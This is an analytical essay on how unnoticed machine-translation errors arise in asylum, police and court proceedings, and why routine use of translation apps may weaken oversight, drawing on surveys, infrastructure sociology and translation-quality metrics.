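# Unnoticed Errors in High-Stakes Machine Translation and the Oversight That Survives Routine Use

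## How machine translation enters asylum, police and court work

Machine translation is software that converts text or speech from one language into another. The term covers services such as Google Translate and DeepL, handheld devices that speak the result aloud, and general chatbots such as ChatGPT when used to translate. Google Translate alone handles about a trillion words a month for more than a billion users, according to figures Google released in the spring and reported in *AI översätter en biljon ord i månaden* (Colliander, 2026).

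*Sociotechnical Effects of Machine Translation* (2025) repeats an old rule of thumb that the level of automation in translation should match the value, risk and shelf-life of the text. Unlike an online review, a statement in an asylum claim has a high risk and a long shelf-life, because officials compare it with later statements, a judge may reread it years afterwards, and one wrong word can make the applicant look like a liar.

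*How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* (2026) lists asylum procedures and legal communication among the settings where use is growing, although by that rule asylum offices, police forces and courts should be among the last places to automate. The cost and scarcity of interpreters explain much of this growth. Hungarian police cited both when they asked other states what tools they used, according to the European Migration Network's *Use of tools to overcome language barriers* (2025). In Germany, Zirwes, Lensing and Zerbin, members of parliament for the AfD party, pointed to the 82.9 million euros that interpreters cost the federal police in 2023 and asked whether the government was considering AI to replace or supplement them (*Kosten für Sprachmittlung im Bundesministerium des Innern*, 2026).

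### How the software works

A current system is a neural network that developers train on very large collections of text, including many sentences paired with their translations. Given a source sentence x, the network writes the translation y piece by piece, a piece being a word or part of one. At each step it computes how probable every possible next piece is, given the source and whatever it has already written:

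P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

A machine translation system produces wording that its model scores as likely, without checking it against the facts of the case or with the speaker. Persian, for instance, has one pronoun for "he" and "she". An English translation usually needs one or the other, so the system uses the likelier one, and nothing shows the reader that it was a guess. Because training favours sentences that resemble what people write, wrong translations tend to be as fluent as correct ones. Experts in Colliander's article warn that the errors that matter are harder to find when the text sounds more natural.

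Translating speech takes more stages than translating text. The usual design, called a cascade, uses speech recognition to produce a transcript, translates the transcript, and reads the translation out in a synthetic voice. Because the translation stage works from the transcript alone, it cannot correct a misheard word, as *Listening or Reading?* (2025) points out, and it loses emphasis and pauses, which can carry meaning.

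In one question about ringworm from *VākQA* (2026), a test of spoken questions in the Indian language Telugu, the speech recogniser transcribed a word as an unrelated one that sounds similar. The system that received this transcript answered "heat", although it had answered "fungus" when given the correct text. *PiDA* (2026) measured the effect of such errors more broadly by comparing translations of clean Vietnamese transcripts with translations of machine-made ones. Quality was between 6.79 and 10.64 points lower for the machine-made transcripts on BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with a human translation.

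Newer models translate speech directly into text in another language. They have not replaced cascade systems, which transcribe speech before translating it and often do as well or better in recent comparisons, according to *PiDA*. Somebody could keep the cascade's transcript, which is in the speaker's own language. But the transcript would contain any speech recognition errors, and finding them would require checking the audio.

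Machine translation works best where training text is plentiful. A low-resource language has little digital text to train on, though it may have many speakers. Pashto, one of Afghanistan's two main languages, is in this group; a report in the AI Incident Database contrasts it with English and Mandarin. Hausa has tens of millions of speakers in West Africa, but the base version of SeamlessM4T, a large speech translation model from Meta, does not support it. *NaijaS2ST* (2026) tested the model on Hausa anyway and found that it often left the speech untranslated or repeated words. For Central Kurdish, *English to Central Kurdish Speech Translation* (2026) first had to build a collection of training material. A fluent sentence with the wrong verb is worse for the person whose claim depends on it than repeated words are, because the error is harder to see.

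Machine translation replaces or supplements the work of interpreters, who render speech as it happens, and translators, who render written text. The US immigration enforcement agency, ICE (2025), spent $4.5 million in fiscal 2024 on interpretation, translation and transcription, which turns audio into text. A second translator can check a written translation because the source text normally survives, whereas the words an interpreter heard are gone unless someone recorded them. An interpreter can, however, ask the speaker to repeat herself. In *Section 3.10. Interpretation services* (2024), the EU's asylum agency, the EUAA, describes interpreters as important throughout the asylum procedure and not only at the main interview, so a machine can take an interpreter's place at many points.

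### One claim, from first contact to appeal

The asylum claim below combines practices from several countries, and a single applicant may not encounter all of them. It follows the stages Stübinger (2026) sets out in *Screening und Asylverfahren in Deutschland* for Germany under the EU rules in force since June 2026 (screening, access to the procedure, interview, examination, decision), with an appeal at the end.

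At the border, an officer chooses the translation tool. FedScoop reported in 2024 that US border agents use Google Translate by voice, text and video with people entering and leaving the country. Aid organisations told Angelika Adensamer and Laura Jung that Austrian border guards and Frontex, the EU border agency, also use translation tools (*Navigating Technologies in Asylum Procedures in Austria*, Verfassungsblog, 2025). A conversation translated by phone enters the file only if the officer writes it down, and the officer then records the machine's version of what was said. Police at a roadside stop are in much the same position, and some now wear body cameras that translate.

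If the applicant is detained, a private contractor may decide whether to use machine translation. ICE's revised standards of June 2026 let contractors use machine translation or generative AI for "noncritical communication", a category that includes intake and replies to grievances, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday. Homer Venters, a specialist in prison health care, objected that grievances often contain urgent medical information. Belgium's Immigration Office uses a handheld Vasco translator in closed centres, including to notify people of decisions and clarify earlier statements, but not for asylum requests or medical conversations. For privacy reasons, an internal directive also forbids recording the translated conversations and requires staff to delete the device's history, so nobody can later check the translation against what the detainee said.

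The written claim comes next, and the applicant or her lawyer may choose how to translate it. In 2023 the UK Home Office sent questionnaires to applicants from five countries, including Afghanistan and Eritrea, and required answers in English. Jenrick (2023), then immigration minister, wrote that people who could not read or write English might turn to charities, friends, family or "online translation tools". The same letter asked for certified translations of supporting documents, such as birth certificates, but an applicant could use a free app to translate her own account of why she fled. Unless she kept a draft in her own language, there was no original to check. Jenrick promised that nobody would be refused on the questionnaire alone and that officials would distinguish minor translation errors from real discrepancies. The exercise ended in December 2023, and interviews have since become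 more common again, according to AIDA's *Regular procedure*.

Lawyers also use translation apps. The Taipei Times (2023) reported a case in which attorneys missed a crucial detail of domestic abuse because the app kept breaking down until they ran out of time, not because it mistranslated the detail.

The interview is the most firmly protected part of the asylum procedure. EU law entitles applicants to a human interpreter there, as Verfassungsblog notes. None of the 21 states that answered the European Migration Network's *Use of real-time speech translating devices in the asylum process* (2023) reported using such devices in asylum interviews, though Czech police were testing them. Human interpretation also leaves a record. The German asylum office told Tünews international's *Translation during interviews* (2026) that it records the applicant's preferred language in the file and can interrupt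 a hearing to bring in another interpreter.

The United States has gone further with machine translation. ICE has a real-time translation tool, built with Microsoft, for immigration interviews. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) found that the tool had been running since June 2025, but that until July 2026 the public inventory listed it as not yet deployed. An applicant can learn from the corrected entry that the agency has the tool, but not whether an officer used it in her interview.

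Officials also use machine translation on material that applicants did not submit in translation. In 2019, ProPublica's *Google Says Google Translate Can't Replace Human Translators* revealed that US immigration staff had been told to use Google Translate to vet refugees' social media posts. ICE has used AI to translate emails and the contents of phones, according to Just Security. Austrian authorities told Adensamer and Jung that they use DeepL for reports on conditions in applicants' home countries. This use of machine translation is visible only if the official who quotes a translation says how it was made.

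*The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, by the Open Rights Group, reports that since April 2026 all UK asylum caseworkers have had a tool they can use to summarise interview transcripts before a decision, and that claimants do not learn when it was used on their case. The tool does not translate, but a mistake in the English transcript can pass into the summary. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, observes that the claimant may correct the transcript but never sees the summary.

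Witnesses can also introduce machine translation into an appeal. Lee (2026), in *AA v SOSHD*, describes a UK tribunal decision of October 2026 in which a witness had supplied a letter supporting the appellant. He first said that his daughter had translated it. The judge then noticed a sentence at the end that offered to recast the letter as an affidavit and closed with "let me know and I can adjust it". When asked about it, the witness explained that he had written the letter in Arabic, had ChatGPT translate it, and had his daughter compare the two versions. The appellant's solicitors had filed the letter without noticing the sentence, which was the only sign in the file of machine translation.

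### The argument in four premises

From cases like these one can build a general claim about machine translation in official work. It uses two terms in a fixed sense. A consequential error is a mistranslation that changes a legal meaning, a fact at issue or the speaker's apparent credibility. An unnoticed error is one that nobody able to correct it recognises before the decision is made. The claim runs:

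1. Machine translation makes consequential errors in asylum, police and court settings.
2. The people present usually cannot detect them.
3. Routine use removes the outside scrutiny that would.
4. Formal rules often leave translation out.

Therefore such errors go unnoticed.

Tests on real case material could overturn the first premise if they covered the languages applicants speak and found that errors hardly ever affected anything of legal weight. Anecdotes can't settle the question. The Taipei Times article reported one translator's estimate that 40 percent of the Afghan asylum cases he had worked on had run into problems because of machine translation, but that is a single estimate, and "problems" could mean many things. The premise also requires machine translation to be used where the decisive words are spoken, and the European replies of 2023 suggest that it mostly was not used in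 asylum interviews. Interpreters make mistakes too, which doesn't refute the premise but matters greatly in deciding what to do about machine errors.

Evidence that people in the room catch a good share of errors would weaken the second premise. Those people might be a bilingual relative like the witness's daughter, an officer who knows some of the language, or a user who translates the output back into the original and finds that the meaning has changed. But Verfassungsblog notes that mistakes can go entirely undetected when the parties share no language. Overconfidence may make this worse. *AI Literacy for Legal Translation* (2026) cites a survey of Polish legal practitioners who highly trusted generic machine translation and showed little awareness of its risks.

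The third premise is that supervisors, auditors, judges and reporters stop looking at a tool once it becomes ordinary. This is the hardest premise to test because it is a causal claim. It would be false if people still regularly checked familiar translation tools, or if they had never scrutinized them in the first place. In 2023, Context already described the extent of machine translation in US immigration work as unclear amid a broad lack of transparency. If agencies were simply not disclosing their use of it, habit doesn't explain the lack of scrutiny.

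The fourth premise has clear counterexamples. The US government classes ICE's interview tool as "high-impact", the category for AI that can serve as a principal basis for decisions affecting rights or safety, and requires testing and an appeal process for it. Bulgaria requires a sworn translator for official purposes and holds that person responsible for the result, whether or not they used software. By contrast, the Department of Homeland Security classed the tools that translate emails and phone contents as not affecting rights, reasoning that a human reviews the output. The premise is only about what often happens, so a few good rules do not refute it, but rules covering most of the points along the claimant's path would.

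The first two premises explain why the people in the room miss an error, and the last two are meant to explain why nobody outside catches it later. The conclusion fails in any case where someone makes one competent check in time. It is also hard to test on known cases, because an error that appears in a news story or a judgment is one that somebody noticed, though perhaps too late. To estimate how many errors go unnoticed, someone has to compare a random sample of translations with the original words, which is possible only where an agency has kept them.

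## What it means for a tool to become invisible infrastructure

The third premise, that routine use removes outside scrutiny, depends on an idea from the sociology of technology. Sociologists who study infrastructure use the word for roads and cables, but also for software, forms, standards and other things that people rely on to do some other job. A tool becomes invisible infrastructure when it is so embedded in routine work that its users no longer notice it. For example, an officer who uses a translation app to ask a family where they slept last night is thinking about the family and hardly about the app.

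*‘It’s like talking about how I use a pencil’* (Nurminen and Havumetsä, 2026) found much the same attitude among Finnish journalists, who had worked machine translation into many of their tasks. People don't check a pencil before using it, and treating machine translation the same way is probably fine for much of what journalists do with it, but an asylum office has more reason to check.

### Eight properties, tried on a translation app

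The usual starting point is *Steps Toward an Ecology of Infrastructure*, a 1996 paper by the sociologist Susan Leigh Star and Karen Ruhleder. They had studied a computer system meant to help biologists share data, and found that the biologists preferred the early web. They asked *when* something is infrastructure, because they thought a thing becomes infrastructure only in relation to what some group of people is doing. The water supply is infrastructure to a cook making dinner, but something to fix to a plumber. They listed eight properties of infrastructure, some of which fit an official's translation app better than others.

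| Property | What Star and Ruhleder meant | An official's translation app |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddedness | It sits inside other structures, social arrangements and technologies. | Good fit. The app runs on a phone the officer already carries, and its output goes into an ordinary case file. |
| Transparency | People need not reinvent or assemble it for each task. | Good fit. The officer picks a language and speaks. |
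| Reach or scope | It extends beyond one event or one site. | Good fit. The same service can handle a roadside stop, a detention intake and a witness's letter. |
| Learned as part of membership | Newcomers to a group come to take it for granted, while outsiders have to study it. | Partial fit. Recruits copy their colleagues, but most of them already used the app in private life. |
| Links with conventions of practice | It shapes a group's habits, and those habits shape it. | Partial fit. Officers learn to speak in short sentences, while interview forms stay much as they were. |
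| Embodiment of standards | It connects to other tools in a standard way. | Good fit for the software, which agencies can build into their own apps. No standard fixes how accurate the translation must be. |
| Built on an installed base | It grows on top of what exists and inherits its limits. | Good fit. The systems learn from existing text, so a language with little text gets worse translations. |
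| Becomes visible upon breakdown | People notice it when it stops working. | Poor fit. A flat battery stops the conversation, but a mistranslation usually doesn't. |

Star repeated the list in *The Ethnography of Infrastructure* (1999) and added a ninth property, that people repair and change infrastructure piece by piece. Machine translation entered official work this way, one officer and one office at a time. The software itself fits the description less well, because a provider can replace the model behind an app overnight for every user. An agency that tested the app in March may be relying on a different system by June without having decided to switch.

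Vieira (2026), in a book on machine translation in public services, points out that keyboards and light bulbs must meet set standards before they can be sold, while translation systems have no accepted standard of accuracy to meet. Standard connections between programs can also hide where a translation comes from. US border officers use an app called CBP Translate, which the Department of Homeland Security describes as the work of its own border agency. The agency developed, or at least commissioned, the app, but Google's service produces the translations. A traveller could reasonably think that the US government stands behind the wording.

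### Disappearance, names and normality

Three better-known ideas sound similar but lead to different conclusions. In 1991 Mark Weiser, a computer scientist at the Xerox research centre in Palo Alto, opened an article in *Scientific American* with the line "The most profound technologies are those that disappear". He meant this as a goal for designers, who should make computers as easy to use as a street sign, which a passer-by reads without noticing that she is reading. Because she can read, she will work out what happened if the sign is wrong and she ends up in the wrong street. Weiser was describing competent users whose attention a better design would free, and an officer who does not speak Pashto is not a competent user of Pashto output, however smooth the app.

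Moorkens (2025), in *The machine translator's visibility*, takes up this point through the philosopher Don Ihde, who wrote about technologies so familiar that people barely notice them. Ihde saw some confusion in wanting a technology's benefits without being aware of its presence, because people who want this overlook how the technology changes what they perceive. Moorkens accepts that unnoticed machine translation does little harm in casual use, but he argues that users should be aware of it as the risk rises, which is close to the opposite of Weiser's advice. He cites proposals to label raw machine output and to deliberately add some friction to tools so that people do not use them unthinkingly.

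The second idea is that as soon as AI works, no one calls it AI any more, a remark usually credited to John McCarthy, who gave the field its name. Machine translation is a fair example. Researchers have worked on it since the 1950s, and many people who use Google Translate daily would not say they use AI. The remark is only about the name, though, and whether an agency calls its translation software AI doesn't determine whether it tests the software. The name matters mainly where a rule or a register applies to "AI". ICE's interview translation tool, for instance, appeared in a public inventory because the inventory covered AI.

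In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against treating AI as a new kind of being that may escape human control, and compare it to electricity and the internet. In their view, such technologies can change a society deeply, but only over decades, because organisations have to rearrange their work around them. They also think people keep the means to govern these technologies along the way. "Normal" here doesn't mean trivial or unnoticed. If anything, the essay gives grounds for optimism about oversight, since societies already know a lot about regulating normal technologies.

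Translation apps can spread without an institution adopting them, which fits poorly with one part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. They expect AI to spread slowly where mistakes are dangerous, partly because institutions there are cautious about what they adopt. But a nurse or a constable already has a translation app and can start using it mid-conversation without asking anybody.

### When a breakdown interrupts nothing

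Star's examples of breakdown are a server that goes down, a bridge that washes out and a power blackout. Each failure stops the person who was relying on the infrastructure, so that person learns of it without having to inspect anything.

A mistranslated answer can go unnoticed because it need not interrupt the conversation. The applicant speaks, the app produces a grammatical English sentence, and the officer writes it down and asks the next question. *Reaching multilingual communities* (Orrego-Carmona, Ghosh and Valdez, 2026) describes a Swiss study in which people who talked through translation apps in simulated meetings reported smooth conversations, while professional interpreters who watched noted omissions and wrong pronouns.

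Translation apps do break down in Star's sense when they lose their connection, crash, or print gibberish. The attorneys in the Taipei Times report knew that their app was failing. But these signals show whether the app is running and whether its output reads like a sentence, and give little information about whether the sentence is translated accurately.

This creates a difficulty as the software improves. The number of unnoticed errors depends both on how many errors there are and on what share of them people catch:

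unnoticed errors = errors × (1 − share noticed)

Better software makes fewer errors, but people may also notice a smaller share of them, because garbled sentences are the easiest errors to spot and tend to disappear first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an old system made 20 errors in 100 sentences and 15 were obvious nonsense, which left 5 unnoticed. If a new system made 8 errors and only 2 were obvious, 6 would go unnoticed. The new system would be better by any ordinary measure, and users would have good reason to trust it more, yet slightly more errors would get past them. With other numbers, fewer would. Users can't tell from how smooth their conversations feel whether the number of unnoticed errors has risen or fallen.

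Star gave the main reason to doubt that such errors are invisible to everyone. In the 1999 article, she observed that one person's infrastructure is another's obstacle. Most people use a staircase without thinking about it, but it is a barrier to someone in a wheelchair. Machine translation may be a similar obstacle for the applicant, who knows at once that something is wrong when she hears the officer's question in odd or insulting Dari.

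When the officer's question is mistranslated into Dari, the claimant can tell that it makes no sense, but not what he meant to ask. She has no idea when her own answer is mistranslated, because she can't read the English version, which matters most for her claim. The officer can read it but has nothing to compare it with.

An applicant who notices an error may still be unable to get it corrected. To object, she has to use the same app and feel free to tell an official that his equipment is wrong. If she cannot, the errors count as unnoticed even though she knows the conversation is going badly, because the file will not show that she noticed them.

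Two cases in Vieira's book show how such errors reach people who can act. In 2023, the Chinese version of the New York City planning department's website described the Chinese Communist Party as having a say in planning decisions. Google's software had mistranslated CPC, the abbreviation for the City Planning Commission. A spokesperson said that nobody in their circle at work had come across such an issue before. That may have been true, but an office that could not read its own Chinese pages would not be expected to notice one, while anyone who read Chinese could see the mistake. A British mental health advocate had been using Google Translate to give detained patients information about their rights, and learned that the text was almost unintelligible only when an interpreter happened to mention it. The website was public and had many readers, and the advocate had an interpreter to talk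 to, but a conversation over a phone at a border post has neither safeguard.

### How far the objections go

In a 2013 survey of the field, the anthropologist Brian Larkin called the claim that infrastructure is by definition invisible "flatly untenable", words that Hesmondhalgh (2022) quotes with approval in *The Infrastructural Turn in Media and Internet Research*. Dams, bridges and pylons are easy to see, and governments often build them to be seen doing so. For Larkin, people produce visibility for their own purposes, so a researcher should ask who makes a system conspicuous or inconspicuous, and why.

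This objection is partly right. A handheld translator on the table between an officer and an applicant is in plain view, and police forces that buy body cameras with a translation feature may well hold a press event. If the third premise requires the tool itself to be invisible, it is often false. The premise still holds if it is about whether anyone checks the output. Everyone in the room may know that an app is translating, and even that such apps make mistakes, without knowing that it has just turned "my cousin" into "my brother". The tool itself may be out of sight only later, when a judge reads an English sentence in a file and nothing marks it as machine-translated.

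In their 2007 article *Out of Order*, the geographers Stephen Graham and Nigel Thrift describe the constant repair that keeps cities running. Infrastructure is always breaking in small ways, so it is never invisible to the people who mend it. On this view, "invisible" describes how infrastructure looks to comfortable users, and researchers who repeat the word overlook the electricians and other workers who maintain it.

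The objection is harder to apply to translation because it is unclear who the electricians are. Engineers at Google or Microsoft monitor average quality across enormous numbers of sentences, but they do not see the asylum file. An agency's IT staff keep the app available. Interpreters and bilingual colleagues could repair a particular translation, and sometimes do, but in most offices they do it as a favour rather than as part of their job. Graham and Thrift are right about systems that have a repair crew, but a translation app usually has one only for its software, with nobody assigned to correct individual translations.

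Hesmondhalgh complains that researchers have stretched the word "infrastructure" until it covers almost anything. He cites academics who apply it to the internet in general, algorithms, Wikipedia, and social relations that they consider basic. He finds several of Star and Ruhleder's properties of infrastructure banal, because one could say of any "organization" or "culture" that it is embedded in other arrangements and reaches beyond a single event. He also endorses Frederiksen and Schmidt's criticism of the claim that a thing is infrastructure only in relation to its use. Taken literally, they say, the claim would mean that a chair is a chair only while someone is sitting on it. A cook, a plumber and a city planner deal with a water system in different ways, but they all know it is the same system.

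The table above is open to the first of these charges, since an official's stapler would also fit it fairly well. Most of the properties describe how a tool fits into work, which is not evidence that people have stopped checking what it produces. Hesmondhalgh's deeper point is that writers on infrastructure call things fundamental but seldom explain what causes what. The third premise is a causal claim, so calling a tool infrastructure isn't enough to support it. Star and Ruhleder's narrow distinction about breakdown seems to be the one worth keeping, because it has a testable consequence. Users will learn on their own of failures that interrupt their work, but someone has to look for the rest.

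### Whether habit dulls attention

Automation complacency means monitoring an automatic system less closely than one should and missing its failures as a result. In a 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, volunteers at a simplified flight simulator steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system watched the engine gauges and corrected any fault. The volunteers were supposed to catch the occasional fault that the system missed. They caught roughly four fifths of these when the system's reliability kept changing, but about a third when it stayed constant, because they had learned not to look.

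Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this and later work in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) and concluded that complacency appears when other tasks compete for a person's attention, that experts show it as well as beginners, and that simple practice does not remove it. An official interviewing someone through the app is also filling in a form, thinking of the next question and judging whether he believes what he hears. The app's performance will also seem steady to him, since he won't notice most of its failures.

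Every volunteer in the simulator could read the gauges, but an officer who speaks no Dari would miss the wrong verb even if he gave the app his complete attention, so complacency cannot be the reason he missed it. It could explain why he stops taking the precautions available to him, such as asking again when an answer seems strange, calling an interpreter, or writing in the file that he used an app. Complacency applies most directly to people who know some of both languages and could catch errors if they looked. Experiments on translation itself are needed to measure how well they do.

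Complacency also concerns individuals, whereas the third premise is mostly about supervisors, auditors and judges. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan described how whole organisations stop seeing a problem. Engineers and managers at NASA and its contractor came to accept damage to the rubber seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets. The seals were not designed to be eroded by hot gas. When this happened on an early flight, the engineers analysed the damage, judged the risk acceptable and flew again. The next shuttle came back safely, and they began to expect such damage. On a cold morning in January 1986, a seal failed and seven people died. Vaughan named this process the normalisation of deviance. She insisted that the people involved had followed their procedures and were not reckless, and that each decision looked reasonable in light of the previous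 one.

This might also happen with a translation app. The first time a member of staff uses one against official advice, it feels like an exception for an emergency, and nothing visibly goes wrong. After fifty such conversations, it is how the ward or the station deals with people who don't speak English, and a new colleague learns it as the procedure. Translation errors are harder to detect than the damage to the shuttle's boosters was. NASA recovered the boosters from the sea after each flight, so engineers could measure the erosion and had real evidence to argue about. Staff who use an app know only that the conversation ended, which it could have done with any number of errors. Even when a mistranslation does harm, the result may be a refusal letter that looks like every other refusal letter.

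### What British and Finnish officials report

The largest body of evidence on actual use comes from Vieira (2024), in *Uses of AI Translation in UK Public Service Contexts*. Between February and April 2024, he surveyed people in health and social care, legal services, emergency services and the police, recruited through Prolific, a paid panel of online volunteers. Of the 2,520 who gave valid answers, 33 percent had used machine translation at work, and 829 of these users completed a longer questionnaire. İlkılıç, Koponen and Nurminen (2026), in *Automatic translation in public services*, adapted the questionnaire for the Finnish public sector in autumn 2025 and received 449 usable responses, 88 of them from police officers.

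| | UK, 2024 | Finland, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Had used machine translation at work | 33% | 82% |
| *Among users:* | | |
| Used it at least once a week | 18% | 51% |
| Typically decided for themselves to use it | 68% | 83% |
| Said their employer recommended it | 15% | 6% |
| Had heard it mentioned in workplace training | 11% | 42% |
| Felt at least somewhat confident using it | 89% | 95% |

In the UK, 96 percent of users had used Google Translate and 58 percent had used their own device. More than half had used the software to talk with someone in the same room, and 78 percent had used it for frontline tasks or information for the public. They were very satisfied, and 89 percent disagreed that it had made their work more difficult. Yet few of them could have judged the output. The languages they most often needed were English and Polish, but 93 percent were native English speakers and the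 foreign language they most often knew was French. Their satisfaction is good evidence that the conversations kept moving, but not that the translations were right. Just under a third (262) said they also drew on people who spoke the language.

Vieira's findings on policy are the most relevant to scrutiny. For 72 percent of users, workplace training had never mentioned machine translation, and another 8 percent said they had never had any training. National Health Service guidance for primary care advises against using it, and some local NHS bodies have answered information requests by stating that their staff do not use it. Vieira was surprised that as many as 124 users said their employer recommended it, and he suspects that some of them were describing what colleagues do rather than written policy. A facilities manager quoted in his later book supports this. Asked about the recommended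 procedure, the manager described a telephone service with human interpreters, but said that most of the staff use Google Translate because the provider has to pay each time the service is used. This is a small, clear example of what Vaughan described.

A few of the people who told Vieira that they had never used machine translation at work went on to describe occasions when they had. One recalled, apparently while typing the answer, having used Google Translate to talk with an Italian woman who had dementia and was losing her English. Vieira concludes that the 33 percent is an underestimate, and that for many professionals such uses are not memorable. Any oversight system that relies on staff to report when they used the software will have the same problem.

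More than 80 percent of the survey's respondents worked in health or social care, and only 4 percent in the police. Vieira left out government administration, and with it asylum caseworkers. The answers show that staff commonly used machine translation on their own initiative and that training largely left it out. But because he questioned people only once, the survey cannot show whether there was more scrutiny before the software became familiar. There may never have been any. The staff's own explanations point to cost and time at least as much as to habit. One nurse said that interpreters have to be booked and that the bookings rarely match when they are needed.

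The Finnish figures weaken the idea that people stop discussing a tool once they use it routinely. Finnish users turned to the software far more often than British ones, and were almost four times as likely to have heard about it in training. The comparison is loose, though. İlkılıç and colleagues recruited through conferences, personal contacts and emails to public bodies, and warn that their sample does not represent the Finnish public sector. Their respondents worked in different services, often translated between languages they partly knew, and answered a year and a half later, when many employers had begun to talk about AI in general. A "mention" in training may also have been one slide in a course on something else. Still, the figures are some evidence that a tool can become more ordinary and more discussed at the same time.

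Awareness of risk does not seem to be enough either. Orrego-Carmona and colleagues surveyed charities and local authorities in the West Midlands of England and got 45 valid responses, mostly from managers. Local government staff named the widest range of dangers, including legal and medical ones, but this awareness had not led their organisations to set more rules. The sample is small, though the pattern fits Vieira's findings.

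This evidence supports a weaker version of the third premise than the one usually stated. There is decent evidence that staff routinely use translation apps with little supervision, and good experimental evidence that people who could catch automation's failures pay less attention when it runs steadily and seems competent. There is no direct evidence that outside scrutiny of translation existed and then faded. Perhaps such scrutiny has to be set up deliberately, and a tool that arrives on people's phones gives nobody an occasion to do so.

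### Elevators and aircraft

Elevators and airliners are at least as ordinary as translation apps. Passengers ride in both without checking them, but other people inspect them closely, so familiarity doesn't have to end scrutiny.

British law normally requires whoever is responsible for a workplace passenger lift to have a competent person examine it every six months. The examiner must be independent enough to judge the lift impartially, and must notify the authorities of any defect that could soon cause serious injury. In aviation, regulators certify the aircraft, airlines service them on a schedule, recorders store data from each flight, and independent investigators study accidents. Since 1976, pilots in the United States have also been able to report their own mistakes in confidence to a system that NASA runs.

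An examiner inspects the lift on a set date whether or not anyone suspects a fault, so passengers' attention plays almost no part. That is the main difference from a translation app, which people check only if somebody in the conversation becomes suspicious, and fluent output gives them little reason for suspicion. Inspection can still fail, as it did with the shuttle. Its engineers examined the seals carefully, but their organisation was under pressure to launch, which is a reason to want examiners who don't answer to the people in charge of the launch schedule.

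Two features of elevators will be hard to reproduce in machine translation. An elevator that passes an examination in March will probably be much the same machine in April, so a single test covers thousands of journeys. A translation system meets new sentences every day, so a good result on one set only roughly predicts how it will do on the next. The victims of elevator and aircraft accidents are also easy to identify, and public anger after such accidents did much to bring about inspection laws. When someone loses an asylum claim because of a mistranslated verb, the applicant and the press may never find out.

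Another difference, which is easier to remedy, is that a lift has an owner with legal duties. When an officer opens a free translation app on a personal phone, it is unclear who would have to arrange an inspection or what would be inspected. Four organisations in the West Midlands survey sent in more than one response, and in some of these, colleagues disagreed about whether their organisation used machine translation at all.

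## Which translation errors matter, and who can detect them

Translation has no agreed list of dangerous errors to look for first. Most published scores measure a text's general quality rather than whether it would mislead an official.

A consequential error may change a legal meaning, as when an applicant says that soldiers questioned her and the app translates "questioned" as "arrested". Translating "my cousin" as "my brother" changes a fact, which matters if the claim rests on what that relative did. A much smaller error can damage her credibility. If she says that she hid for "about three weeks" and the app drops the "about", the file will show a contradiction when she says 25 days at the next interview, even though her first answer was an estimate.

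No official would misunderstand a clumsy translation like "The soldiers they came in night to house of us." One such sentence seldom does any harm, but a whole page of them can, because it may make the speaker sound evasive. The dangerous errors often look normal. In one Pashto asylum claim the error involved a pronoun, and in one American police stop it involved the verb "buscar".

Whether an error matters depends on the case as well as the words. A wrong date for a cousin's wedding is harmless unless an official uses the wedding to test whether the applicant was in Kabul that month. An annotator who sees only the sentence and its translation can tell that the date is wrong, but not how the error will affect the applicant. An error can also matter without changing the result, because the official may have had other grounds for the decision.

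### How researchers score errors

The best-known scheme for classifying translation errors is Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). An annotator who knows both languages marks each incorrect stretch of text and gives it a type and a severity. *From Handcrafted Features to LLMs* (2024), a survey, lists seven groups of error types: terminology, accuracy, linguistic conventions, style, locale conventions (such as date formats), audience appropriateness, and design and markup. The severity levels are no error, minor, major and critical. Each level has a weight, and the weights of the marked errors add up to a penalty.

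Evaluators usually deduct 1 point for a minor error and 5 for a major one, but researchers disagree about how much to deduct for a critical error. *Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation* (2024) gives 10 as the weight that MQM suggests, while *LQM* (2026) uses 25. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), a large study of how people evaluate translations, dropped the critical level because its definition often depends on context. It kept a weight of 25 only for passages too garbled to analyse, and used 0.1 for minor punctuation errors. Dropping the critical level was sensible for comparing systems on general text, where nobody knows how readers will use the translation, but an asylum office needs that level more than any other.

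*LQM* turns the penalties into a score out of 100 by dividing them by the length of the text:

score = max(0, 100 × (1 − sum of weights ÷ number of words))

A translation with a critical error can score higher than one with only minor errors. If a translation of a 4,000-word interview transcript has 80 clumsy phrases, each a minor error, it scores 100 × (1 − 80/4,000) = 98. A translation that is flawless except that it has "my brother" for "my cousin", a critical error with a weight of 25, scores 99.4, even though that error could lose the applicant her case. Raising the weight doesn't help much, because a single error would need a weight of 400 to bring the score down to 90. An average like this is a reasonable way to choose between two systems, but a poor way to find out whether the translation of a particular interview contains a serious error.

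Many evaluations now use a quicker method, Error Span Annotation (ESA), in which annotators mark errors as minor or major and then score the whole passage from 0 to 100. ESA has no critical level either. The MQM instructions printed in *Error Span Annotation* (2024) describe a major error as one that seriously changes the meaning, makes the text difficult to read or makes it less usable, so a sentence that is hard to read can get the same label as one that refers to the wrong brother.

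### The arithmetic of a long interview

An applicant has more reason to care whether anything grave went wrong at all than about the average. If each utterance has probability p of containing a consequential error, and errors are independent of one another, the chance that an interview of n utterances contains at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The term in brackets is the chance that one utterance comes through safely, and all n of them have to.

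| Chance of a consequential error per utterance | 50 utterances (a short police stop) | 400 utterances (a long interview) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 33% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 87% |
| 2% | 64% | over 99.9% |

On these assumptions, a system that translates 99.5 percent of utterances without a consequential error would still make at least one such error in almost nine out of ten long interviews. To keep the chance below 5 percent per interview, the system could make no more than about one consequential error in 7,800 utterances.

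No published test seems to have measured p for an asylum interview. The nearest figures come from medicine. In 2019 Elaine Khoong and colleagues tested Google Translate on emergency department discharge instructions and found a risk of significant clinical harm in 2 percent of the sentences translated into Spanish and 8 percent of those translated into Chinese. Current systems are much better, so these rates are probably too high for the same texts today. But the instructions were written English, which is easier to translate than a frightened person's speech through a phone.

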